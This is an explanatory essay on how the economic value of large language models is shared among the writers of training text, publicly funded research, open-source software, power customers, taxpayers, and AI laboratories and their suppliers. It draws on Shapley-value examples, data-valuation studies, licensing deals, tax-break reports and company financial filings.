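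The Shapley value, the averaging rule that Mulligan applied, avoids this. It gives each party 50, because each is equally likely to arrive second and be credited with completing the model.

If a second, identical laboratory is added, the model is still worth 100, because a second copy adds nothing. There are six possible orders of arrival.

| Order of arrival | Who completes the model |
|---|---|
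| Text, laboratory A, laboratory B | Laboratory A |
| Text, laboratory B, laboratory A | Laboratory B |
| Laboratory A, text, laboratory B | Text |
| Laboratory B, text, laboratory A | Text |
| Laboratory A, laboratory B, text | Text |
| Laboratory B, laboratory A, text | Text |

With two laboratories, the text completes the model in four of the six possible orders, so its share rises to about 67 and each laboratory gets about 17. The text's marginal contribution is still 100, but each laboratory's has dropped to zero because the other could replace it. The text's share rose because laboratories became easier to replace, not because the text improved.

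The same thing can happen to writers. If there is one laboratory and it needs only one of two newspaper archives, the laboratory gets 67 and each newspaper gets 17.

These calculations credit a laboratory with nothing if it arrives before the text, which assumes that the text's owners could withhold it. On the open web they mostly can't, so a laboratory that arrives first already has the text and can produce the whole 100 by itself. The text then adds nothing in any order and gets no share, even though the models learn just as much from it. A single laboratory gets 100, and two laboratories get 50 each, though in practice competition would pass most of this on to users.

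So someone who says the text deserves 67 is either imagining that writers could refuse to supply it or believes that their credit shouldn't depend on whether they can. Researchers have tried to replace these invented numbers with real ones, but each method measures something slightly different.

### What it would cost to write the text again

One way to value the text is by what it would cost to replace. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what a company would have to pay people to write, from scratch, as much text as each of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 was trained on. It assumes that writers produce 30 words a minute, which leaves almost no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. That is about a fifth of a cent per word, or $150 for a 70,000-word novel.

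Even at those rates, the text would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models, and more than $10 billion for many recent models. Realistic rates would give much higher figures. The same method values the Encyclopaedia Britannica at $85,560, but its publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition before printing it.

Kandpal and Raffel's estimate is a good measure of how little the companies paid compared with the work that went into the text, but not of what the text is worth to them. Text can be expensive to produce and still be worth little, as a handmade copy of every telephone directory ever printed would be. They also counted words without considering quality, so a page of spam adds as much to their estimate as a page of Darwin.

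The ratio to training cost is also hard to interpret. The estimates put the text behind GPT-4 at 300 times the cost of training the model, and the text behind DeepSeek-V3 at 6,000 times. The second figure is higher partly because DeepSeek trained its model so cheaply. A more efficient training method would raise the ratio again, even if the text stayed the same.

If laboratories had to pay by the word, they would also use fewer words. In the formula from Google DeepMind that Kasy uses, the part of a model's error that depends on text is proportional to 1/D^0.28, where D is the amount of text. Leaving out a tenth of the text raises that part by about 3 percent. If the whole dataset would cost $10 billion to replace, leaving out a tenth would save $1 billion. A laboratory would start by dropping the least useful tenth.

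Kandpal and Raffel compared the cost of replacing the training text with the revenue of ten organisations that train large models. The cost was more than 10 percent of a year's revenue for eight of them, and more than a full year's revenue for three. Few companies earn enough economic rent to pay a debt of that size, so people who want to charge it have to treat writers as suppliers who are owed payment, like a farmer who sells wheat to a bakery.

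### Models trained with and without some of the text

Another approach is to test how much worse a model performs when some of the text is left out of its training data. Companies rarely say what they trained on, and training a large model twice is expensive, so researchers have relied on indirect evidence or smaller models.

In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) studied Books3, a collection of about 196,000 pirated books that one person had put online for training language models. They tested commercial models on 12,916 books, of which 6,349 were in Books3. For each book, they took up to 100 short passages, removed a name from each, and asked the models to fill it in. One passage came from the children's novel *The Lightning Thief*, and the missing name was Grover. Such a name is nearly impossible to guess without having read the book or a lot about it.

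Popular books are more likely to be pirated and also more likely to come up elsewhere on the web, so simply comparing books inside and outside Books3 would be misleading. Jia and Nagaraj used the year of publication instead. The pirate library behind Books3 was most active in the 2010s, so a book from 2014 was much more likely to be in the collection than one from 2022. If the year affects a model's score only through Books3, the differences between years show how much having the full text affects that score. Jia and Nagaraj also adjusted for each book's popularity and ratings.

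Having a book in Books3 raised the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o by 21 to 23 percent. For GPT-3.5, which averaged about 12 names right out of 100, that meant about three more. Models from Anthropic and Google and a large Meta model gained 7 to 9 percent, and a small Meta model had no measurable gain. The gains were larger for less popular books, presumably because fewer reviews and summaries could substitute for the books themselves.

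Sag, in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, objects to calling Jia and Nagaraj's result a gain in performance. Other researchers had used the same test to find out which books a model has memorised, and someone who uses a chatbot to draft a letter or summarise a contract doesn't care whether it can recall a minor character's name. He thinks the result shows that Books3 had a detectable effect on the models, but almost nothing about how useful they are. Jia and Nagaraj acknowledge that their test is narrow. Their result is still useful evidence that a single source can make a difference, but it doesn't measure that difference in money.

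The National Library of Norway led a broader test because the Norwegian government wanted evidence for a scheme to compensate authors. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) compares models of the same size trained on one of two collections. The smaller collection had 40 billion words and excluded books and newspapers for which publishers control the copyright. The larger one had 82 billion words and included them. The researchers trained every model on the same total amount of text, repeating the smaller collection about three times and the larger one about twice. They also trained one of the models further on nine different selections, such as only newspapers or only fiction.

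Adding both books and newspapers to the training data tended to improve results on 28 tasks, including translation, summarising and questions about the world. Adding fiction seemed to make them worse. By this measure a novelist's marginal contribution is negative, and a payment scheme based on it would give novelists nothing, although they brought some of the best-known lawsuits. But none of the tasks tested how well a model could write a story.

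In the Norwegian comparison, the researchers also added more foreign text to the larger collection to keep the proportions of each language the same, so some of the improvement may have come from that text rather than the copyrighted material. Norwegian is a small language in which publishers' books and newspapers make up a large part of everything written, whereas a model trained mainly on English has many more substitutes for them.

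*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) tests how a model's performance changes when its developer excludes text from websites that refuse AI crawlers. General knowledge hardly suffered, but performance in biomedicine fell, likely because thousands of sites explain how vaccines work but few publish the detailed results of a particular trial. The test left most of the web in place, because most text comes from sites that still admit crawlers.

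All these tests remove some of the text and keep the rest, so they measure how easily the remaining text can replace what is missing. In the example with two newspapers, removing either one loses none of the value, but removing both loses all of it. Public text as a whole could therefore be essential even if removing one publisher barely affects a model.

### Calculating shares from training runs

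Shapley values could in principle divide the credit among all the sources at once, but calculating them exactly requires training a model on every possible combination of sources, and 20 sources have more than a million combinations. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a shortcut that samples 64 random orders for adding the sources and trains small stand-in models, at most 1,280 for 20 sources. Small models may be poor stand-ins, though. Jia and Nagaraj found that having a book's full text helped a large Meta model but not a small one from the same family.

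Paying people by Shapley value can also be unstable. *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a platform that divides a fixed budget among creators, each of whom can join or stay out. In one case, there is no stable outcome under Shapley payments, because whichever creators have joined, at least one creator would do better by joining or leaving. If the platform instead pays creators in proportion to their marginal contributions, a stable outcome always exists. When each creator's costs are small compared with the budget, the platform also gets at least about half of the best result possible within that budget.

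If a scheme pays creators by marginal contribution, the pay of a creator who is easy to replace depends on whether its substitutes also join. When two interchangeable newspapers both join, neither gets paid, because each adds nothing to what the other already provides. When only one joins, it gets the whole budget.

The economist Glen Weyl, who founded RadicalxChange, and the computer scientist Raul Castro Fernandez think AI companies can avoid most of this work because they already have the information they need. In *How AI Companies Can Pay Fair Rates for the Content They Need*, they propose using the scaling laws and the data mixture (the proportions of different kinds of text) that every laboratory produces when it trains a model. The scaling laws, combined with some economic theory, would show how much of the model's value to credit to the data as a whole, and the mixture would show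 how to divide that amount among the sources.

Suppose that journalism is 1 percent of the text a laboratory has collected but 4 percent of the text it trains its model on. The laboratory evidently thinks journalism is more useful than the average text. If the scaling laws imply that data accounts for 30 percent of the value of a $10 billion model, journalists and their publishers would receive 4 percent of that $3 billion, or $120 million.

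The method addresses the companies' complaint that valuing each document would cost more than the document is worth. As RadicalxChange points out, a fair division among kinds of contributor doesn't require an exact price for every sentence. And because the text was mostly free when laboratories chose their mixtures, the mixtures should reflect how useful each source was, not how much it cost. That would change once payments depended on the mixtures, because a laboratory could then save money by using a little less journalism, or by having a model paraphrase it and labelling the result as another kind of text.

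A figure like the 30 percent is much harder to justify. Scaling laws predict a model's errors, but nobody has a reliable formula for how much revenue fewer errors bring in. *How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* (2026) points out that the usual scaling laws also value data only by its quantity, as if every text were equally useful.

It is also hard to separate the contribution of text from that of chips. In the DeepMind formula, the compute needed for training is roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of text. If a laboratory chooses the model size and amount of text that give the fewest errors for a given amount of compute, increasing either by 1 percent would reduce errors equally. But a model can't read more text without using more compute, so some of what looks like the contribution of text is the contribution of chips, and the equal effects don't show that text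 deserves half the credit. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) lists the lack of a separate measure of compute as a weakness of the standard formula, and proposes a formula that counts the distinct text a model has separately from the total text it reads, including repeats.

### What buyers have paid

Market prices don't require these calculations, because someone has paid them. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list several. AI companies have paid $5,000 per book for titles from HarperCollins, which splits the money equally with the author. OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for its own services, and pays the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith $16 million a year. Jia and Nagaraj report that the academic publisher Taylor & Francis received about $10 million for access to more than 3,000 journals, or roughly $3,300 per journal.

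Most prices in data deals are secret. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) lists 73 publicly announced deals but gives amounts for only 16, totaling $677.3 million. Six of the 73 mentioned sharing revenue with the people who made the data, and only one of those six had a published amount, $2,500. The published prices may not be typical, since publishers have more reason to announce large payments than small ones.

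The largest payment is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, about $3,000 per work. That is close to what HarperCollins gets for a licence, but the settlement was for piracy, not training, so the two figures together are not evidence of a going rate for books.

*Involuntary Credit* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that American courts can award authors damages set by statute for each infringed work, without proof that they lost money. The minimum is normally $750 per work, and the maximum for deliberate infringement is $150,000. For the roughly 500,000 works in the settlement, the total could have been anywhere from $375 million to $75 billion. Both sides settled within that range based on what they thought a jury might do. The amount didn't depend on how much any particular book contributed to Claude, and every book counted equally.

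The table shows what the different methods imply for one novel of 70,000 words.

| Method | Amount |
|---|---|
| Buying one copy, which one judge considered enough for training | About $15 |
| Paying someone the minimum wage to type as many words (Kandpal and Raffel) | $150 |
| Anthropic's settlement, before costs and fees | About $3,000 |
| HarperCollins licence, half of it for the author | $5,000 |

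The licence price is 33 times the replacement cost. If every text earned as much per word as a HarperCollins book, a dataset that Kandpal and Raffel value at $10 billion would cost more than $330 billion. No laboratory could pay that, so the licence price must reflect what a publisher with a legal department can get for a limited number of well-edited books, rather than the value of an average text.

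### Why prices may reflect bargaining power

A licence gives a laboratory access to the text and protection from a lawsuit. Suppose a laboratory already has a newspaper's archive and believes there is a 10 percent chance that a court will make it pay the newspaper $1 billion. It should be willing to pay up to $100 million for a licence even if the articles add nothing to its model. A newspaper that can't afford to sue would get much less for identical articles.

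Quartz (2026) contrasts News Corp, which has lawyers and a large archive, with an individual, who has no bargaining power over their Spotify or Instagram history unless many people pool theirs. RadicalxChange makes a similar point about writers and artists. Each negotiates alone, if at all, with a company that usually already has the work, and competition law discourages them from negotiating together. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) says that licensing happens between the largest developers and the largest rights holders and can't cover most of the content that models learn from. An unpaid forum user's posts have the same market price as spam, zero, although the posts probably improved the models.

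Sellers also know less than buyers about what their text is worth. A laboratory can train small models with and without an archive to see how much it helps, but the archive's owner can only guess. *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy* (He, Yang and Zhao, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this situation in which the better-informed buyers underpay. Suppose one archive is worth $10 million to a laboratory and another $50 million, but their owners can't tell which is which. A laboratory that offers each owner the same modest price has a good chance of buying both.

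Jia and Nagaraj conclude that publishers of unusual material should have more bargaining power, since it is harder for models to learn the same things elsewhere. That is reasonable if the publisher can withhold the material. But an obscure author whose book is already in a pirated collection has very little power, even though the full text made the most difference for books like theirs.

Prices can therefore be higher or lower than what the text contributes. They are good evidence of what particular owners could demand under American law at the time, but they would be much better evidence of value if owners could refuse and the laboratories didn't already have copies.

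### What is changing the share

Public text should become more valuable as laboratories run out of new supplies. According to Quartz, the research group Epoch AI estimates with 80 percent confidence that laboratories will have used all publicly available human text sometime between 2026 and 2032. *Practical Scaling Laws* describes laboratories as starting to choose between paying for new text and training again on text they already have, a choice they did not face when text was free.

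Companies can also get more training data from the same text by having a model rewrite it. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) estimates that, for fairly small models, the best training mix is roughly 40 to 60 percent rewritten web pages. Rewriting makes it harder to trace credit, but each rewritten page still starts from one that somebody wrote. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) measures how much fresh text each word of reused or derived text can replace, on a scale from zero to one, and finds that the figure falls as models grow. The models in those experiments had at most 600 million parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, so the result may not carry over. If it does, the largest laboratories will need new human writing more than anyone else.

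Other changes reduce the share of public text. Laboratories now pay specialists to write problems and example answers. Mercor, which connects laboratories with these experts, has revenue of about $450 million a year, about two-thirds of the total disclosed for the 73 data deals above. The experts agree on their pay beforehand, so this data is an ordinary cost rather than something the companies took from the public. Reinforcement learning reduces the share further by letting a model find solutions that nobody wrote down, but it still starts from a model that learned language from public text.

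Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in what models can do in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Kaplan was discussing how to limit the pace of AI development, but if he is right, defenders of the companies could argue that the laboratories deserve most of the credit for the improvement.

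Public text can account for much of a model's total value even when it accounts for little of the growth in that value. Suppose that the text and a laboratory together made a model worth 100, and that a new training method raises its value to 300. The method is responsible for all of the growth, but it adds the extra 200 only when both the text and the laboratory are present. If we treat the method as a third party, the Shapley values are about 117 for the text, 117 for the laboratory and 67 for the method. The text's share falls from 50 percent to 39 percent, but the amount credited to it rises from 50 to 117.

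The 67 belongs to whoever invented the method, which isn't necessarily the laboratory either, because the laboratories learned many of their methods from published research.

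## What public science and shared infrastructure contribute

Much of the published research that AI laboratories learned from began with public money. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton developed the foundations of reinforcement learning decades before anyone used it to train a chatbot. In 2025 they received the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for that work. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2025) reports that the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US public agency, supported Barto's work through its programmes in robotics, AI and cognitive science.

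Backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust each connection in a neural network after a mistake, became widely known through a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. They acknowledged funding from the US Office of Naval Research and a private foundation. In 2009, Fei-Fei Li's group at Princeton published ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that grew to about 14 million. Its researchers had grants from both the NSF and companies such as Google. Workers hired through an Amazon website labelled the photographs, which strangers had posted on the web. In 2012, Hinton and two students in Toronto used ImageNet to train a neural network that recognised objects far better than its rivals, and Google bought their company the next year.

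Google researchers invented the transformer, but they built it on attention, a technique that lets a model weigh how much each other word matters to the one it is processing. Researchers at the University of Montreal had introduced attention for translation in 2014, with funding from Canadian public agencies. Google's team showed that a model could drop most of the older components and rely on attention, which made training much faster. They tested this partly on 4.5 million pairs of English and German sentences, many of them from European Parliament proceedings that publicly paid translators had translated.

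Advanced chips also depend on both public and private funding. Factories print them with extreme ultraviolet light, a technique that American national laboratories worked on for the Department of Energy. When the government cut the funding in the 1990s, a group of chip companies led by Intel paid the laboratories about $250 million to continue. The Dutch company ASML then spent many years and billions of euros turning the results into machines it could sell.

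These histories show who paid for the research, but not what would have happened without that funding. Several people worked out versions of backpropagation independently, so the marginal contribution of any one grant may be small, as it was for each of the two interchangeable newspapers. Cancelling all the grants would have done far more harm than cancelling one. Canadian and European taxpayers also paid for some of this work, so they have as good a claim as the Americans whom Sanders's fund would pay.

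### What a dollar of research returns

Economists can avoid tracing individual grants by comparing all research spending with all economic growth. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, imagine that a country stops all research for one year and then resumes the same projects. It saves a year's research budget, but it reaches every later level of income a year late. The benefit of a dollar of research is then

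(g / r) / s

where g is the yearly growth in income per person, r is the discount rate (how much less a benefit counts for each year people wait for it) and s is the share of national income that goes to research. For the United States, g is 1.8 percent and s is 2.7 percent. With a discount rate of 5 percent, being 1.8 percent poorer in every future year costs 36 percent of one year's income. Dividing 36 by 2.7 gives $13.30 for each dollar.

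Jones and Summers then relaxed their assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | Benefit per $1 of research |
|---|---|
| Research pays off immediately and causes all growth | $13.30 |
| The discount rate is 10 percent | $6.70 |
| Benefits take 20 years to arrive | $4.90 |
| New ideas also require all the investment that gives workers more equipment | $4.00 |

The estimate counts all spending, so it includes failed projects. But it would be too high if much of the growth came from workers learning on the job. It also combines public and private research, so, as Clancy notes in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, it can't show whether government research does better or worse than the average.

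Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, looked at government research separately. Comparing research budgets with growth would be misleading, because Congress may spend more on research when the economy is doing well. They therefore used only the significant postwar changes in five federal agencies' research budgets that seemed unrelated to the state of the economy. After an increase in non-defence research, productivity rose gradually, and the effect became clear after 8 to 15 years. Some of the rise came from schools, roads and power systems that state and local governments also built, so they subtracted the effect of infrastructure.

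They concluded that a 1 percent increase in the stock of non-defence research raises output by about 0.06 percent. That stock is worth about 3.9 percent of national income, so a 1 percent increase costs 0.039 percent of national income, and each extra dollar adds roughly $1.50 to output a year. Their detailed estimates range from $1.40 to $2.10, and they attribute at least a fifth of postwar productivity growth in American business to this research. They also cite a 2024 study by Arnaud Dyèvre, which used company and patent records instead and attributed about a third of the postwar slowdown in productivity growth to falling government research.

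These figures provide little evidence about AI in particular. Most of the extra non-defence money in Fieldhouse and Mertens's data went to NASA, followed by medical research. Their estimates for defence research were too imprecise to support a conclusion, but military agencies paid for much of the early work on AI, including some of the work on backpropagation.

A high social return also doesn't show which company owes the public money. Suppose the government spends $1 billion on research that adds $1.5 billion a year to output, and several companies use the results for free. If they compete prices down to cost, users get the whole benefit and the companies earn no rent. Federal taxes, at about 17 percent of national income, would still bring in about $255 million a year from the added output, repaying the $1 billion in about four years. This is the best argument for treating ordinary taxes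 as the public's return on science, though the people who pay them aren't always the ones who gained most from the research.

### The cost and value of free software

Open-source software is a good example of how much the cost of a shared input can differ from its value. *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, estimates that rewriting the most widely used open-source packages once would cost $4.15 billion, compared with $8.8 trillion if every company that uses them had to write its own.

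The lower figure comes from a standard formula that converts the amount of code into programmers' working time, which is then priced at wages from 30 countries. The higher figure comes from multiplying the cost of each package by the number of companies using it. According to Heise's news summary, *Harvard study*, those companies were found in two datasets, one of code inside companies' products and one of code on their websites. About 3,000 programmers wrote the code behind some 95 percent of the $8.8 trillion. The estimates leave out operating systems such as Linux.

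Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, objects that if free software disappeared, someone would write each package once and sell copies, so thousands of companies would not write the same program separately. Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou estimated this case in an appendix and got only $177 million. That can't be the full price of replacing free software, though, because nobody would spend $4.15 billion on code that brought in $177 million.

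The estimates differ mostly because people make different assumptions about what would replace the free version. Suppose a package costs $1 million to write and 2,000 companies use it. If each company would otherwise have to write its own, the free package saves them $2 billion in total. If one company would otherwise write it and competition kept that company from charging more than its costs, each user would pay $500, so the free package saves them $1 million in total.

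A free package is worth no more to an AI company than the cost of writing or buying a substitute. A frontier laboratory could afford to replace many of the packages it uses. Google wrote TensorFlow and JAX, two toolkits for training neural networks, and released both for free. Python is the main language of AI research, but the Python code in Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou's sample would have cost only $55 million to write, according to Heise. Free software probably matters more to start-ups, which couldn't afford to replace it, so it helps them compete with the largest laboratories and reduces the rents those laboratories can earn.

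### Who pays for the power

Unlike science and software, electricity is a rival good, so data centres compete with other customers for it. PJM, which runs the power grid in 13 American states and Washington, DC, usually holds auctions three years ahead to pay power plants to be available. According to the trade publication Utility Dive, PJM's independent market monitor blamed data centres for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of one recent auction, and for $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion cost of the last four. PJM serves about 67 million people, so $6.3 billion is about $94 per person, though businesses, including data centres themselves, pay part of it.

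Data centres can add this much because everyone pays the same price for capacity. Suppose existing customers need 100 units of capacity at $100 each, and data centres then ask for another 10, creating a shortage that pushes the price to $150. The existing customers now pay $15,000 instead of $10,000, and the data centres pay $1,500. The extra $5,000 goes to the owners of power plants that already existed. Ricardo's landlords gained in the same way when a growing population forced farmers onto worse soil.

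So the AI companies don't collect most of the extra money. They benefit by not paying the costs they impose on others, and they may impose those costs without building anything. In the December 2025 auction, about $6.2 billion of the cost came from data centres that Utility Dive describes as not yet built, and some such projects have since been cancelled.

In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from these price rises. Joseph Bowring, the head of PJM's market monitor, says they can't keep that promise under the present rules. He wants data centres to contract for their own power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) also recommends that data centres bear the costs and risks of serving them.

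Power lines raise the same problem. Lapp (2026), who represents Maryland's electricity customers, complains that the grid operator PJM has approved $22 billion of new transmission projects, overwhelmingly for data centres, and that Marylanders will pay $2 billion of the cost although few of the data centres are in Maryland.

### Tax breaks for data centres

Most American states also exempt data centres from sales tax on their equipment, which is expensive and wears out quickly. Cobler (2026), in *Texas is giving data centers more than $1 billion in tax breaks*, reports that the Texas exemption cost at most $30 million a year until 2022, but will cost at least $1.3 billion in 2026. In 2023, state officials expected it to cost about $180 million over the 2027 and 2028 budget years, and they now expect $3.2 billion. At least 14 states don't disclose what their exemptions cost, according to a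 report by the watchdog Good Jobs First that Hong (2026) cites in *Big tech is investing millions in data centers*.

Virginia's sales tax exemption for data centres cost $4.05 billion over the five years to June 2025. Scott (2026), in *Data center sales tax break cost state $4 billion over 5 years*, reports the state audit commission's finding that each $1 million of lost tax created 29 jobs and added $6 million to the state's economy. That is about $34,500 in lost tax per job. Cardinal News (2026) describes the exemption as Virginia's second-best economic incentive, based on the commission's figures. These estimates depend heavily on how many data centres would have gone elsewhere without the exemption.

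Even if an exemption is good for Virginia, states as a group can lose by competing with each other. Suppose a data centre would be worth $50 million to either of two equally suitable states. Like the two sellers in the $40 example, the states will compete until almost all the gain is gone, each offering a slightly bigger tax break than the other until the break reaches almost $50 million and the company keeps nearly all of the gain.

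In *State Taxation of Data Centers*, the economist Jared Walczak disputes that sales tax exemptions for data centres are favours. He argues that a sales tax should fall on what consumers buy and not on the machines businesses use to make it, because taxing the machines is a tax on investment. At average rates, a $1 billion data centre without an exemption would owe $58.3 million in its first year. He adds that data centres pay a lot of local property tax. But he also criticises exemptions that states reserve for businesses meeting investment or hiring targets. By his reasoning, an exemption is a subsidy if the state still taxes other businesses on similar equipment.

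Some states have started to withdraw these tax breaks. CBPP, a think tank that opposes them, counts 25 states where legislators proposed limits or repeals in 2026 and eight that passed them, in *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026). Only Maine repealed all its subsidies. Robinson's *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* (2026) reports that Governor Bob Ferguson of Washington State has proposed ending the last exemption for new data centres and forbidding them to raise other customers' electricity costs.

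### What the companies give back

Defenders of the companies can point out that these firms also contribute to the commons. Google published the transformer and gave away BERT, and Meta gave away PyTorch. If using published research creates a debt, OpenAI owes one to Google, and so do the universities that teach the transformer. Governments also intended companies to use public science for free.

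Companies also provide some of the infrastructure that academic science now relies on. *Open Science, Closed Models* (2026) describes how free computing from companies is filling gaps left by shrinking public budgets. The US government's program for giving researchers computing power, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, still has no permanent legal basis. Free computing from companies can be valuable, but it makes academics dependent on the companies whose products they may want to study.

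This defence was stronger when the leading companies published more. Companies that stop publishing can still read everything that universities publish. In 2020, OpenAI disclosed the size of GPT-3 and the mixture of text used to train it. In 2023, the company withheld both for GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Taufer and colleagues quote the Stanford researcher Chris Manning as saying that papers by Chinese companies had become the best way to learn about large language models.

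Researchers have also moved into industry, which hired more than 70 percent of new AI PhDs in 2022. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the federal government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI, as much as Google spent on its DeepMind laboratory alone. Universities therefore train people whose later discoveries may stay secret. The graduates repay some of the cost of their training through tax on their salaries, but that doesn't replace the research they would have published.

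*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that AI systems trained on public papers and biological databases could turn publicly funded knowledge into private patents. It suggests that when a discovery depends on state-funded computing or data, a share of the licensing income could go automatically to the public computing facility. Companies would know the terms before they started, but the charge would make new public research less free to use than the research AI companies built on.

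## Who earns the money in the AI supply chain

Until October 2026, outsiders could only guess whether the leading AI companies made a profit. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* cited a projection that Anthropic would earn an operating profit of $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic then decided to sell shares to the public, which in the United States requires companies to publish detailed accounts. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) appeared on 26 October, and it added its third-quarter results a week later. The actual second-quarter profit was $974 million on revenue of $11.6 billion.

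### What Anthropic earns

The table uses figures from the filing as reported by Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* and by the research firm Sacra in *Anthropic*. The first-quarter costs are longer totals minus the later quarters.

| 2026 | January to March | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
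| Compute and infrastructure | $3.4 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Other costs | $3.0 billion | $5.0 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Operating result | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

The correct figures for the third quarter alone include a net loss of $23.3 billion, an operating loss of $567 million and an "adjusted" operating profit of about $2.5 billion.

Most of Anthropic's net loss is an accounting charge on convertible notes, as Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and may swap the loan for shares worth $1 billion on the day of the loan. If the shares triple in price, the company owes the investor something worth $3 billion, so it records a $2 billion loss although it has paid nobody. These charges came to $94 billion in the first nine months of 2026. They measure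 how much richer the noteholders became, so most of Anthropic's loss is a gain to its investors.

The adjusted profit leaves out $1.1 billion of pay in shares and a $2.0 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Pay in shares is a cost because it gives employees part of the company that other owners would have kept. Matching donations is more like spending profit, though it may help with recruiting. If we count only the pay in shares as a cost, Anthropic earned about $1.4 billion, or 8 percent of revenue.

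Anthropic also takes in more cash than it spends. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that the company collected $3.9 billion from operations in the first half of 2026 and spent only $482 million on equipment, because it rents most of its computers.

Some of the rent may go to employees. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on staff in the third quarter, about 10 percent of revenue and more than three times as much as a year earlier. Suppose an engineer could earn $1 million a year at Anthropic, $950,000 at OpenAI and $300,000 outside AI. Anthropic can't pay her much less without losing her to OpenAI, so almost all her salary is a necessary cost to Anthropic. But the AI industry as a whole would need to pay her only about $300,000 to keep her, so the other $700,000 is rent.

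### OpenAI and Google

The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, so it lost about $21 billion from operations. Nearly half of its costs were payments to Microsoft, so OpenAI paid Microsoft more than it received from its customers. Microsoft is also one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, so it will get a share of any future profits.

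Nobody outside Google can tell how much Gemini earns. Google's parent company, Alphabet, publishes the profit of its cloud business but records the cost of developing its general AI models separately, at group level. Gemini also supports search and advertising, but Alphabet doesn't separate out the model's share of those profits.

### Margins along the chain

The companies that supply the laboratories are much more profitable. The table shows operating profit as a share of revenue, based on the suppliers' published annual results.

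| Company | Role | Period | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chip designer | Year to January 2026 | About 60% |
| TSMC | Chip manufacturer | 2025 | About 51% |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud provider | 2025 | About 35% |
| Google Cloud | Cloud provider | 2025 | About 24% |
| Anthropic | Model company | July to September 2026 | −3% |
| OpenAI | Model company | 2025 | −160% |

Of every $100 that customers paid Anthropic in the third quarter, about $58 went on compute. If the cloud provider had Amazon's margin, it kept $20 of that as operating profit and had costs of $38. If half of those costs were for chips, and the chip designer had Nvidia's margin, the designer kept about $11. Anthropic lost $3 on the same $100. The real split differs, because large customers negotiate discounts, the margins are averages over many products, and some of Anthropic's chips come from Google and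 Amazon.

Profit margins overstate rents in businesses that need a lot of capital, because part of the profit is the normal return that investors require. Suppose a cloud provider earns $35 of profit on each $100 of yearly revenue and needs $200 of buildings and machines to do it. If investors require 10 percent, $20 of that profit is a normal return. TSMC, which also needs a lot of capital, reinvests about a third of its revenue in factories and equipment. Nvidia owns no chip factories and needs little capital, so its lead over the others is even larger in rents than in margins.

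Anthropic's third quarter also gives some evidence that compute was scarce. The company bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, and its filing lists this as one of the main reasons for its operating loss, because such compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts. Part of the difference is normal, since owners who rent out compute for short periods risk having it sit idle. But when chips are scarce, the short-term price also includes scarcity rent. Customers with older long-term contracts keep that rent because they still pay the price they agreed to before the shortage.

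That may be why Anthropic has promised to spend so much in advance. Its commitments total about $895 billion, with about $448 billion due before 2031 and nearly all the rest by 2045. Excluding the first twelve months, the payments due before 2031 average roughly $115 billion a year, more than the $80 billion a year in revenue that Sacra estimates Anthropic was earning by the end of October. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts these commitments with customers' freedom to leave at any time. Customer contracts guaranteed only $13.8 billion of future revenue.

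Anthropic's compute suppliers have secured much of their income, while Anthropic carries most of the risk. It pays the agreed price for compute and keeps the extra income if demand grows faster than expected, but it still has to pay for much of the compute if demand falls short.

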